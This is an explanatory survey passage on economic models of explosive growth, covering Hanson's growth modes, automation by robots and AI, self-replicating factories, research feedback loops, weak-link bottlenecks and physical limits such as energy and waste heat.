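### Hanson's next growth mode

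In Hanson's preferred fit, output has grown in three modes, each with its own doubling time. He forecasts what would happen if a fourth began, and his forecast does not involve infinite output. To learn from one more change of mode, he adds the period before humans, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Change of mode | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up |
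|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to foraging | 34 million years | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Foraging to farming | 224,000 years | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If the next change were as large as one of these, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, a mode at the slow end of this range first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

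The timing is much less certain. Hanson first assumes that the economy grows by about the same factor in each mode before the next one arrives. Foraging doubled output about nine times and farming about eight times. Industry has already doubled it more times than that, so this method puts the next change in 1976 or 1996. If he instead counts how many times each mode's own part of the economy doubled while it was the largest part, he gets 2067 or 2075. Comparisons with brain growth give 2072 or 2120, depending on the method.

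Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time, which he calls remarkably precise, comes from only three ratios, one of which compares brains with economic output. It also depends on how he divides up history. In his four-mode fit, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

We can partly check the preferred fit against what has happened since. In that fit, industry overtakes farming as the larger part of the economy in 2020. Hanson's formula puts the economy's growth rate at that point at the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 percent a year. Growth averaged 3.5 percent in the 2010s, so the world economy was not speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time as the fit requires. Hanson uses the 6.3-year figure to calculate the forecast of a doubling every two weeks, so if that figure is wrong, the forecast is too.

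### How much weight to give these forecasts

The best argument for such forecasts is that more detailed ones tend to assume the future will resemble the recent past. An expert on farming in 1700 would have had little reason to predict the growth of the next three centuries. Hanson says that correct forecasts made before earlier transitions would have seemed as fantastic as his does now. He also refitted his models using only data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, when the actual figure was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. Accelerating curves also have a basis in economic theory, because the population loop implies them.

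The main statistical objection is that history contains very few independent events. Roodman and Hanson each have dozens of observations, but output accelerated sharply only about twice, with the spread of farming and with industrialization. Two events are enough to show that a large change is possible, but not how often such changes happen or how large they usually are.

Curves that fit the same past can also give very different dates. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a page that lets readers adjust von Foerster's equation, a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The ordinary hyperbola that Hanson fitted to output, and rejected in favour of growth modes, reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's equation, fitted to data up to 2019, reaches it in 2047. Growth has been slower than these curves require, so adding recent data makes the predicted date later.

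Supporters can answer that the slowdown may be temporary. Growth also fell behind the trend in the first millennium and then caught up. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation, though he can't tell whether this one will.

Davidson's objection is stronger because it explains the slowdown. Rising output stopped adding people in the leading economies around 1880, so extending the old trend assumes something will restart the feedback loop. Roodman's forecasting equation can't account for this because its only variable is GWP, so an extra trillion dollars raises predicted growth by the same amount whether it feeds more children or pays for larger houses.

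This does not rule out explosive growth, since machines that could do people's work might restart the loop. The historical fit may indicate how strongly growth would accelerate if output once again produced more inventors, but not when that will happen, so there is little reason to prefer 2047 to any other date.

### From population to output

The failure of von Foerster's population forecast is relevant to forecasts of output because population and output followed nearly the same trend until about 1800. It shows that growth can end a feedback loop before reaching any physical limit. An output forecast could fail similarly if growth led people to change how much they invest or how they use new technology.

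Output has already partly followed the same course as population, as GWP growth has slowed since the 1960s, when population growth peaked. The comparison with population suggests watching the growth rate in particular, since a total can stay close to a forecast for years after its growth rate has dropped below the forecast rate.

However, the failure is not evidence that output can't accelerate again. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, but rising income has not led them to limit production in the same way. A factory owner who becomes rich has no obvious reason to buy fewer machines. If machines took over the role that additional people once played, falling birth rates would not stop the loop, although an energy shortage or a task that machines could not do still might.

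## Theory: what happens when robots and AI replace human labour

If machines could do every job people do, including building more such machines, the workforce would again grow with output, as it did before the demographic transition. It could also grow much faster than a human workforce, because a child takes about two decades to become a worker. How much faster the economy would grow depends on what the machines cost, what they produce, and whether they can improve technology.

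### Growth without new technology

Suppose that machines do all the work, land and raw materials are plentiful, and technology never improves. Capital here means everything people or machines make in order to produce other things, from buildings and power stations to robots and the computers that run AI systems. Doubling all of it doubles output, because twice as many machine workers have twice as much equipment. Therefore

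growth rate = (share of output invested) × (yearly output per dollar of capital) − depreciation

where depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year.

In an economy with human workers, this formula gives only temporary growth. If the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less output than the one before, so output per dollar of capital falls until investment only replaces what wears out. When machines are also the workers, output per dollar of capital stays constant and growth continues at the same percentage rate. The table shows two worked cases.

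| | Expensive machines | Cheap machines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output invested | 25% | 30% |
| Yearly output per dollar of capital | $0.33 | $1.20 |
| Depreciation | 5% | 6% |
| Growth per year | about 3% | 30% |

In the first case, capital is worth three years of output, roughly as it is now, and full automation leaves growth about where it is today. Even if the owners invested all output, growth would reach only 28 percent a year. For explosive growth, machines must do all the work and cost little relative to what they produce.

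### How cheap a machine worker must be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated the price at which growth would pass 30 percent with technology fixed. In their model, AI workers do the jobs of people, and firms combine them with ordinary equipment. If s is the share of output invested, growth exceeds 30 percent when the cost of one AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

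With 20 percent of output invested, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on hardware prices and on a guess by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so the true cost could be far above or below the limit. In this model, each tenfold rise in cost cuts growth by about 80 percent, so AI workers at $150,000 each would give growth of only 6 percent, before depreciation.

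The model also assumes that cheap AI workers can manage with very little equipment. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has about $424,000 of capital per worker. In the fastest-growing version of their model, each $15,000 AI worker would have about $6,400. That might be enough for accounting, but an AI worker doing a crane driver's job would still need a crane.

Firms would start buying machine workers at much higher prices than these. In the same model, labour receives 70 percent of output and capital 30 percent, so a worker earns 2.3 times as much as the capital that worker uses. A machine that did the same job and lasted as long as other equipment would be worth buying at up to about $1 million. But an economy that ran entirely on million-dollar machine workers would grow by less than 2 percent a year, even before depreciation. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*,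 Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that if such machines are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Widespread use of machine workers would therefore not by itself show that explosive growth was close.

Automation also requires investment, and at first part of the money comes from workers' savings. Automation may reduce the wages that make those savings possible. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which income from machines and other capital can finance further automation by itself. After that point, falling wages no longer threaten the investment on which growth depends.

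### How fast factories could copy themselves

Growth with fixed technology can be estimated in more detail by asking how long today's factories would need to produce another set of factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steel mills need ore and electricity, for example, and power stations need steel. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder replaces the human workers in the 2017 tables with robots and computers, and leaves production methods otherwise unchanged.

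The technical version of this work is a series of articles. The first four rows below come from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, and the last from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*.

| Use of output | Use of factories | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | Emergency capacity | 1.2 years |
| All reinvested | Every hour of the week | 9 months |
| Partly consumed | Emergency capacity | 2.2 years |
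| Partly consumed | Every hour of the week | 1.2 years |
| All reinvested, with methods adapted to cheap labour | Emergency capacity | 4 to 8 months |

These economies use the same technology as the 3 percent case above but grow much faster because they reinvest far more, run their equipment for longer hours, and build machinery, metal works and power stations instead of houses and shops. The first four estimates also avoid the weakness in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, because each industry keeps as much equipment as it has now.

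The price of robots has little effect on the result because most of the capital is in the mills, mines and power stations where they work. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it earns back its price in about six weeks. With robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy still doubles in just over two years at the current rate of factory use.

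The fastest estimates depend on industries changing their production methods. Since 1947, American firms have saved labour by using more machinery per unit of output. This makes sense when workers are expensive, but it slows self-reproduction. If robots made labour cheap, some older methods would become attractive again. Factories could do without offices and choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder is less sure of these gains, partly because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, not to a fall of more than 90 percent.

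Construction time limits growth more and more as growth speeds up. Suppose new capital takes a fixed time to become useful. Then

growth rate = r × e^(−growth rate × delay)

where r is the growth rate without any delay. If r is 100 percent a year and the delay is six months, growth is about 70 percent. If machines become ten times as productive, so that r is 1,000 percent, growth rises only to about 265 percent. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

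Energy is the other main constraint. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, with current technology, energy production limits growth more than any other sector. Binder estimates that quadrupling the economy would nearly exhaust the world's oil. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at present costs would double in closer to two years than one.

Today's economy could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* simulates the transition, starting from the day when machines can do everything, and uses energy output to measure the economy's size. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes six months to become useful, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

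Robot manufacturing also starts from a very low level. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's current supply of precision gearboxes for their joints would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. They assume human engineers and workers run the factories, and leave out robots that build robots. Binder's simulation passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year, which is ambitious but not drastically different from their estimate.

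Readers of the first article raised two objections. One was that makers of advanced computer chips might not be able to expand fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that higher spending could make up for long delivery times, but admitted not having studied this in detail. The other was that people might not want twice as many goods every year. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves room for only three or four doublings, unless people want still more goods or governments and companies expand to compete with each other.

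The estimates also measure physical output, and Binder does not convert them into gross world product (GWP). If machines became very cheap, doubling their number would increase the value of output by much less than 100%. An economy could therefore double its factories every year while measured GWP grew more slowly.

### When machines also do research

So far growth has been fast but exponential. To see when it accelerates, let X be the stock of machines, including AI workers, and A the level of technology. Output also requires a fixed input such as land, whose share of output is γ (gamma). Owners invest a constant share of output, and a constant s combines that share with the quantity of land. Leaving out depreciation,

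growth rate of X = s × A × X^(−γ)

The more machines there are, the less land each has, which slows growth unless technology improves. Machines now also do the research, so they replace people in the research equation:

growth rate of A = g × A^(φ − 1) × X^ψ

These equations imply how the two growth rates themselves change:

percentage change in the growth rate of X = (growth rate of A) − γ × (growth rate of X)

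percentage change in the growth rate of A = ψ × (growth rate of X) − (1 − φ) × (growth rate of A)

For machine growth to keep rising, technology must grow more than γ times as fast as the machine stock. For technology growth to keep rising as well, technology must grow less than ψ/(1 − φ) times as fast as the machine stock, if φ is below 1. Both can happen only if γ is smaller than ψ/(1 − φ), or

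ψ > γ × (1 − φ)

When this condition holds, the two growth rates approach a fixed ratio that lies between the two limits. From then on, growth is hyperbolic:

growth rate of X = constant × X^B, where B = [ψ − γ × (1 − φ)] / (2 − φ)

The condition for reaching infinity at a finite date is the same as Kremer's for population, with γ as land's share, but Kremer's B is only the part in square brackets. In his model, better technology increases the population while income per person stays constant. Machines, by contrast, can multiply faster only if each one also produces more, so the same improvement in technology causes less acceleration.

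| γ | φ | ψ | γ × (1 − φ) | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.17 | Infinity at a finite date |
| 0.3 | −2.1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 | Infinity, after very slow acceleration |
| 0.4 | −2.1 | 1 | 1.24 | −0.06 | Growth slows down |
| 0.1 | −2.1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.01 | Growth slows down |

With the American estimates of φ and ψ, the condition holds as long as the fixed input's share is below about 32 percent. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in today's economy below 5 percent, so the condition holds by a wide margin if that share stays low.

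The American estimates describe human researchers, however, and adding AI researchers could increase discoveries by more or less than adding people does. Trammell and Korinek mention research suggesting that average ability fell as more people became researchers. Without that decline, ψ/(1 − φ) would be about 0.6 instead of a third, and AI companies could avoid the decline by copying their best system. On the other hand, research may need data from the real economy, which even a million copies of a brilliant researcher could not produce by thinking.

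Even when the condition holds, acceleration can be slow. Suppose the number of machines initially grows by 30 percent a year while technology improves by 1 percent, with γ = 0.1, φ = −2.1 and ψ = 1. Machine growth first dips to about 29 percent, because land per machine falls faster than technology can compensate. It returns to 30 percent after eight or nine years, reaches 60 percent after about 20, and becomes infinite after about 30. If the number of machines initially grew by only 3 percent a year, growth would take about two centuries to become infinite. With γ at 0.4, growth starting at 30 percent would fall to about 17 percent within ten years. For the first decade or two, the cost of machines therefore matters more than whether growth eventually becomes infinite in the model.

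### Davidson's argument and a classification of the models

Davidson set out an early version of this argument in 2021. A colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated about an 80 percent chance that AI would raise GWP growth to 20 or 30 percent a year by 2100. Davidson concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss such a forecast. The reasons included the restarted feedback loop and similar results from models of modern growth. Davidson also argued that even someone who trusts neither kind of model knows that growth has sped up before, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase.

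Economists in the survey Davidson reviewed were much more cautious. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey did not mention advanced AI or the long-run acceleration of growth, or ask about unlikely outcomes.

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises both and predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less. All these probabilities depend on judgments about how completely machines will replace people and how governments will respond, and none follows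 from the equations.

Trammell and Korinek classify models by the kind of work that machines take over. The table simplifies their results.

| Work done by machines | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No fixed resource, constant improvement in technology | The growth rate itself rises exponentially |
| Production | A fixed resource receives 5% of output | Constant, but more than ten times as fast as before |
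| Research | ψ/(1 − φ) is about one third | Slightly faster, and only while population grows |
| Research | ψ/(1 − φ) is above 1 | Hyperbolic |
| Both | ψ > γ × (1 − φ) | Hyperbolic |
| Both | Machines cannot make up for scarce resources, and ψ/(1 − φ) is below 1 | Acceleration, then a slowdown |

Automating production has a more reliable effect on growth than automating research. If machines do only research, people must still build the computers and run the rest of the economy, so the number of human workers continues to limit output. With ψ/(1 − φ) at one third and population growing by 1 percent a year, automating research alone raises long-run technology growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. It could still cause a large temporary increase in research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could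 run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human ones. The increase might last long enough for the virtual researchers to invent machines that automate production.

Automating research may do little for long-run growth in models based on different assumptions about research. In some, experiments must be done in sequence, so more researchers can speed up discovery only up to a limit. In others, a company's profit from an invention ends when a rival improves on it, so faster progress also makes each invention less profitable, which discourages research.

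In most cases where machines do production, workers' share of output falls towards zero. Wages can still rise, because a tiny share of a huge output may be more than a large share of today's. But if machines are perfect substitutes for people and both need a scarce resource such as land, wages may also fall towards zero.

Trammell and Korinek mostly take the ability to automate as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes it a result of growth by letting the economy automate more tasks as it accumulates data. When capital accumulates too, the model economy reaches full automation and infinite output in finite time.

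### Why output cannot become infinite

The equations reach infinity because they leave out limits that hardly matter at today's growth rates, such as construction time. If every machine takes at least six months to build, then work has already begun on all the machines that will come into use in the next six months, and their number is finite. The same is true of each later six-month period. So as long as φ is no higher than 1, even a short minimum construction time keeps output finite at every date.

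The equations also let machines substitute for land without limit. With γ at 0.1, halving the land available to a given stock of machines reduces output by only 7 percent, however little land there was to begin with. That may be a fair approximation while land is plentiful, but it can't be right when the machines barely fit on the land. As resources become scarce, their owners are likely to receive a larger share of output, which in effect raises γ until the condition for acceleration no longer holds. New ideas could also run out, which would lower φ. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues similarly that when AI improves itself, progress becomes infinite in the simplified equations but would reach limits in reality.

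The model must fail at some unknown point before the date when it predicts infinite output, so it can't show how large the economy will become. Physical limits give a better idea. Trammell and Korinek estimate that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to output, a 5,000-fold increase in output would need about as much energy as all that sunlight.

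Heat would probably become a problem much earlier, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models Earth-like planets whose inhabitants' energy use grows exponentially. In the model, the surface warms, which harms living things and eventually leaves the planet without liquid water. On Earth, a fiftyfold increase in energy use would bring it to about 1 percent of the sunlight at the surface. If all that energy came from sources that add new heat, such as nuclear reactors, it would warm the planet about half as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the surface anyway.

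| Increase in output | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 78 years | 9 years | 3.3 years |
| 50-fold | 132 years | 15 years | 5.6 years |
| 5,000-fold | 288 years | 32 years | 12 years |

Output could increase enormously before reaching these limits, but at explosive growth rates it would reach them within years or decades. Using energy more efficiently would delay this only briefly. If the economy needed a tenth as much energy for the same output, growth of 30 percent a year could continue for about nine more years.

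## Simulations of partial automation in production and research

The fastest growth in the previous section came from full automation. But machines will probably be able to do some tasks long before others, and people will have to do the rest in the meantime. How much growth speeds up during that period depends on whether doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another.

### How a few human tasks can limit output

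Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, firms use more of the cheaper task but spend a smaller share of their money on it. This seems to have happened with computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

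The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 1/2. If there are two groups of tasks, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂ and weights a₁ and a₂, total output Y follows

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂

Average speed on a journey follows the same rule. Suppose a trip takes five hours by train and five on foot. Even an infinitely fast train leaves five hours of walking, so the average speed can at most double. In the same way, if machines make unlimited amounts of the tasks that now account for a share s of output, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For any σ below 1, the factor is

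[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of output with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Most of the gain in output comes from automating the last tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1/2, unlimited productivity in the first half of tasks doubles output, while extending it from 90 to 99 percent of tasks multiplies output by ten. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited productivity in a single task makes output infinite.

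The general result goes back to Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They stated it in terms of the fraction of tasks that machines do, which is hard to observe, whereas Jones and Tonetti use shares of output. The idea of a weak link comes partly from another of Kremer's 1993 papers. He named that theory after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

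Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by at most about 2 percent if σ is 1/2 or lower. According to Conversable Economist, in the published version of Charles Jones's essay on AI, output rises by only 19 percent when unlimited AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives this figure when σ is 0.2.

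That calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next. An earlier version by Jones and Tonetti assumes that cognitive labour and other labour each account for a third of output and that σ is 0.3, which also gives a gain of about 19 percent. But if the cognitive workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, twice as many people would be doing those tasks and output would rise by about 48 percent. Retraining would take time, so the gain might start near the lower figure and approach the higher one.

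### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti built a model to see how growth changes as machines take over more tasks. In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms switch to machines when both cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises later, because machines keep improving at the task faster than people would have.

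Better machines raise output, and part of the output pays for research. New ideas from that research improve the machines further, which lets the machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The model uses the research equation from earlier sections with ψ = 1 and φ = −2, but replaces the number of researchers with research spending.

To fit the model to American history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had done at different dates. No such statistics exist, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one. For private business as a whole, it estimated that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The automation rate, which is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, has been about 1.7 percent since 1950.

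With that rate, the model implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. It also implies that at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had never taken over any new tasks. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic", and the results are very sensitive to it. If the true automation rate were half their estimate, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a seminar they gave in February, reports an earlier estimate of the gap of 5 points.

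They simulate two futures. In one, automation follows the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. The newest figures are in the slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a May 2026 talk. Jones calls the second future "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

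| | Past pattern continues | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person, 2040 | 2.3% a year | 13.0% a year |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |

If the past pattern continues, income per person in 2060 is only 15 percent above its old trend. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the American trend. It models an economy that already resembles the computer industry, so its dates are probably too early for the actual economy.

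Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with three assumptions about the last tasks left to people. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their own work. Those workers end up with all the income because machine output becomes so cheap. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite, which happens before 2060 in the fast simulation. In the third case, the share of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

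If the past pattern continues, these assumptions make almost no difference for about 75 years. In the third case, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but it reaches only about 3 percent by 2080. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, raising the automation rate in this case from 1.7 to 1.75 percent would make the feedback strong enough to produce infinite income. Nobody can measure automation precisely enough to tell from the model whether growth would eventually explode. The model's forecast for the next few decades is more robust, provided that automation continues at anything like its past pace.

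### Whether AI will follow the past pattern

Critics reject that condition. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that Jones and Tonetti's own model should produce the same result if these dates replace theirs.

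The two sides disagree even about particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of them for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Its reason is that AI systems now carry over what they learn from one task to another, which earlier machines could not. The historical figures would hardly show this change, because some end in 2017 and none goes beyond 2023.

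The criticism is correct about how the model works. A low elasticity holds growth back only while an essential input grows slowly, and if machines could do every task, human labour would no longer limit growth in this way. The 2030 date is much less certain, because it rests mainly on rapid progress in computer tasks and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of the model as well as its dates. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task, but companies would have a strong reason to work on bottlenecks, since removing one would make them a lot of money. The model also has no AI systems that specifically improve AI, and no stock of digital workers that grows when companies invest in it. And AI might change the research equation, for example by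 helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ.

The assumption that firms switch to machines gradually may also not suit AI. If a new system could suddenly do a task at a hundredth of the human cost, productivity would jump at once instead of rising slowly afterwards. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their finding that automating a task brings no immediate gain holds only when automation is smooth.

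They respond to the charge of relying on the past partly by pointing to the fast simulation, which they describe as an extreme. They expect the truth to lie between the two simulations. In the talk, Jones gives examples of automation that took longer than experts expected. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, an American defence research agency. These cases show that people can remain essential to a job even when most of it is automated, but they are weaker evidence about systems that can learn the whole job.

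*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a later paper published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, makes the pace of automation an input instead of taking it from history. Anton Korinek, who has also worked on models of explosive growth, Charles Jones and their colleagues calculate what would happen by 2030 in three scenarios, with σ set at 0.5.

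| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Workers receive 45 percent of all income, down from 60 percent, and almost a fifth of those in cognitive occupations have no job. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher because those jobs have become the bottleneck. The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's progress correspond roughly to the substantial scenario.

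Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios, but they show that a model with weak links can still produce double-digit growth within a few years if automation is fast enough. The 15 percent growth comes almost entirely from cognitive work because the paper leaves out rapid progress in robots.

### Feedback from automated research

Automating research could matter more than automating production, because better technology raises the output of every remaining worker. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. In the second, higher output across the economy pays for more research,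 which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column for general readers, the same economists write that if every sector were automated equally, the threshold for explosive growth would be only 13 percent of tasks.

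A rough comparison with the previous section shows how low this is. Suppose σ is 1, workers receive 60 percent of output, and production and research use people and machines in the same proportions. Let h be the share of output that still goes to people after automation. People are now the input that doesn't grow with output, so the condition for explosive growth becomes

ψ × (1 − h) > h × (1 − φ)

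With ψ at 1 and φ at −2, h must fall below a quarter, so machines must take over about 58 percent of the work people do now. Davidson and colleagues get a much lower threshold by modelling technologies separately. In computer hardware, the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen far more slowly, relative to the progress made, than in other fields. Automating a hardware research task therefore adds much more to the feedback than automating a typical task.

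According to the column, the threshold depends only on labour's share of output, the difficulty of finding ideas, and the share of tasks automated. The list omits the elasticity, σ, which makes sense if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, automating any fixed share of tasks short of 100 percent would not be enough, because the remaining human tasks would limit both production and research.

History supports an elasticity (σ) below 1. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines have taken over more than 70 percent of the tasks people did in 1950. If σ had been 1 and nothing else had changed, workers' share of output would have fallen by a similar proportion, but it fell only from about 65 to 58 percent. The remaining human tasks became more valuable as machines took over the others. People also moved into new kinds of work, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, passing a threshold of 13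 percent would probably not be enough by itself.

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automated share keeps rising fast enough. This is a much stronger requirement than 13 percent, and it makes the result depend again on the pace of automation. Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the scenarios for 2030, where faster research raises workers' productivity by well under 1 percent. The effect is this small because physical tasks hold research back and the model leaves out some of the feedback, so Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound.

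The feedback could be strongest in AI software, where researchers need few physical materials. *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The software improved faster. In the paper's model, this means AI systems could keep speeding up their own progress even without more chips.

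Such a rapid improvement in software might add little to economic growth. If better AI only made existing software tasks cheaper, output would rise by about 2 percent. It would rise much more if the same AI could design robots, run companies or take over other work that people do now. One camp often uses "progress in AI" to mean doing the same tasks more cheaply, while the other uses it to mean doing new ones.

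### Experiments, regulation, energy and the wish for human service

Research also has slow tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI system might take over those decisions, but it would still have to wait for crops to grow, patients to respond to a drug or a new AI system to finish training.

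In 2025, Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, applied the bottleneck argument to research. By the same formula, if experiments account for half the cost of research and σ is 1/2, an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double the pace of discovery. They might speed it up further by designing more informative experiments or replacing some with simulations. The paper on software explosions also discusses two obstacles, months-long training and costly computing, and concludes that AI researchers might find ways around both.

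In a 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine arguments against explosive growth and consider most of them unlikely to be decisive. They leave several questions open, including how strictly governments will regulate AI, whether physical bottlenecks will slow production, and how quickly firms will automate. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody can yet be very confident of it.

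Regulation can require humans to do a task even when a machine could do it better. A law might require a human doctor to approve every prescription, or give local residents a say over every power station. These approvals could hold back much of the economy if other tasks depended on them. Countries that relaxed such rules would have an economic advantage, which makes a worldwide limit harder to maintain. But governments have kept strict rules on nuclear power and new medicines for decades despite the cost, so competition doesn't guarantee that the rules will disappear.

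Energy, land and materials would remain bottlenecks even after full automation. Bayesian Investor expects such limits to replace human labour as the main constraint after 2030. How soon they would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose natural resources account for 5 percent of output. If their supply stayed fixed while all other inputs became unlimited, output could grow about 20-fold with σ at 1/2, or 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Growing at 30 percent a year, output would reach these limits in about eleven and five years respectively. Scarce resources could therefore end explosive growth without preventing it from starting, and new solar panels or mines would delay the limit.

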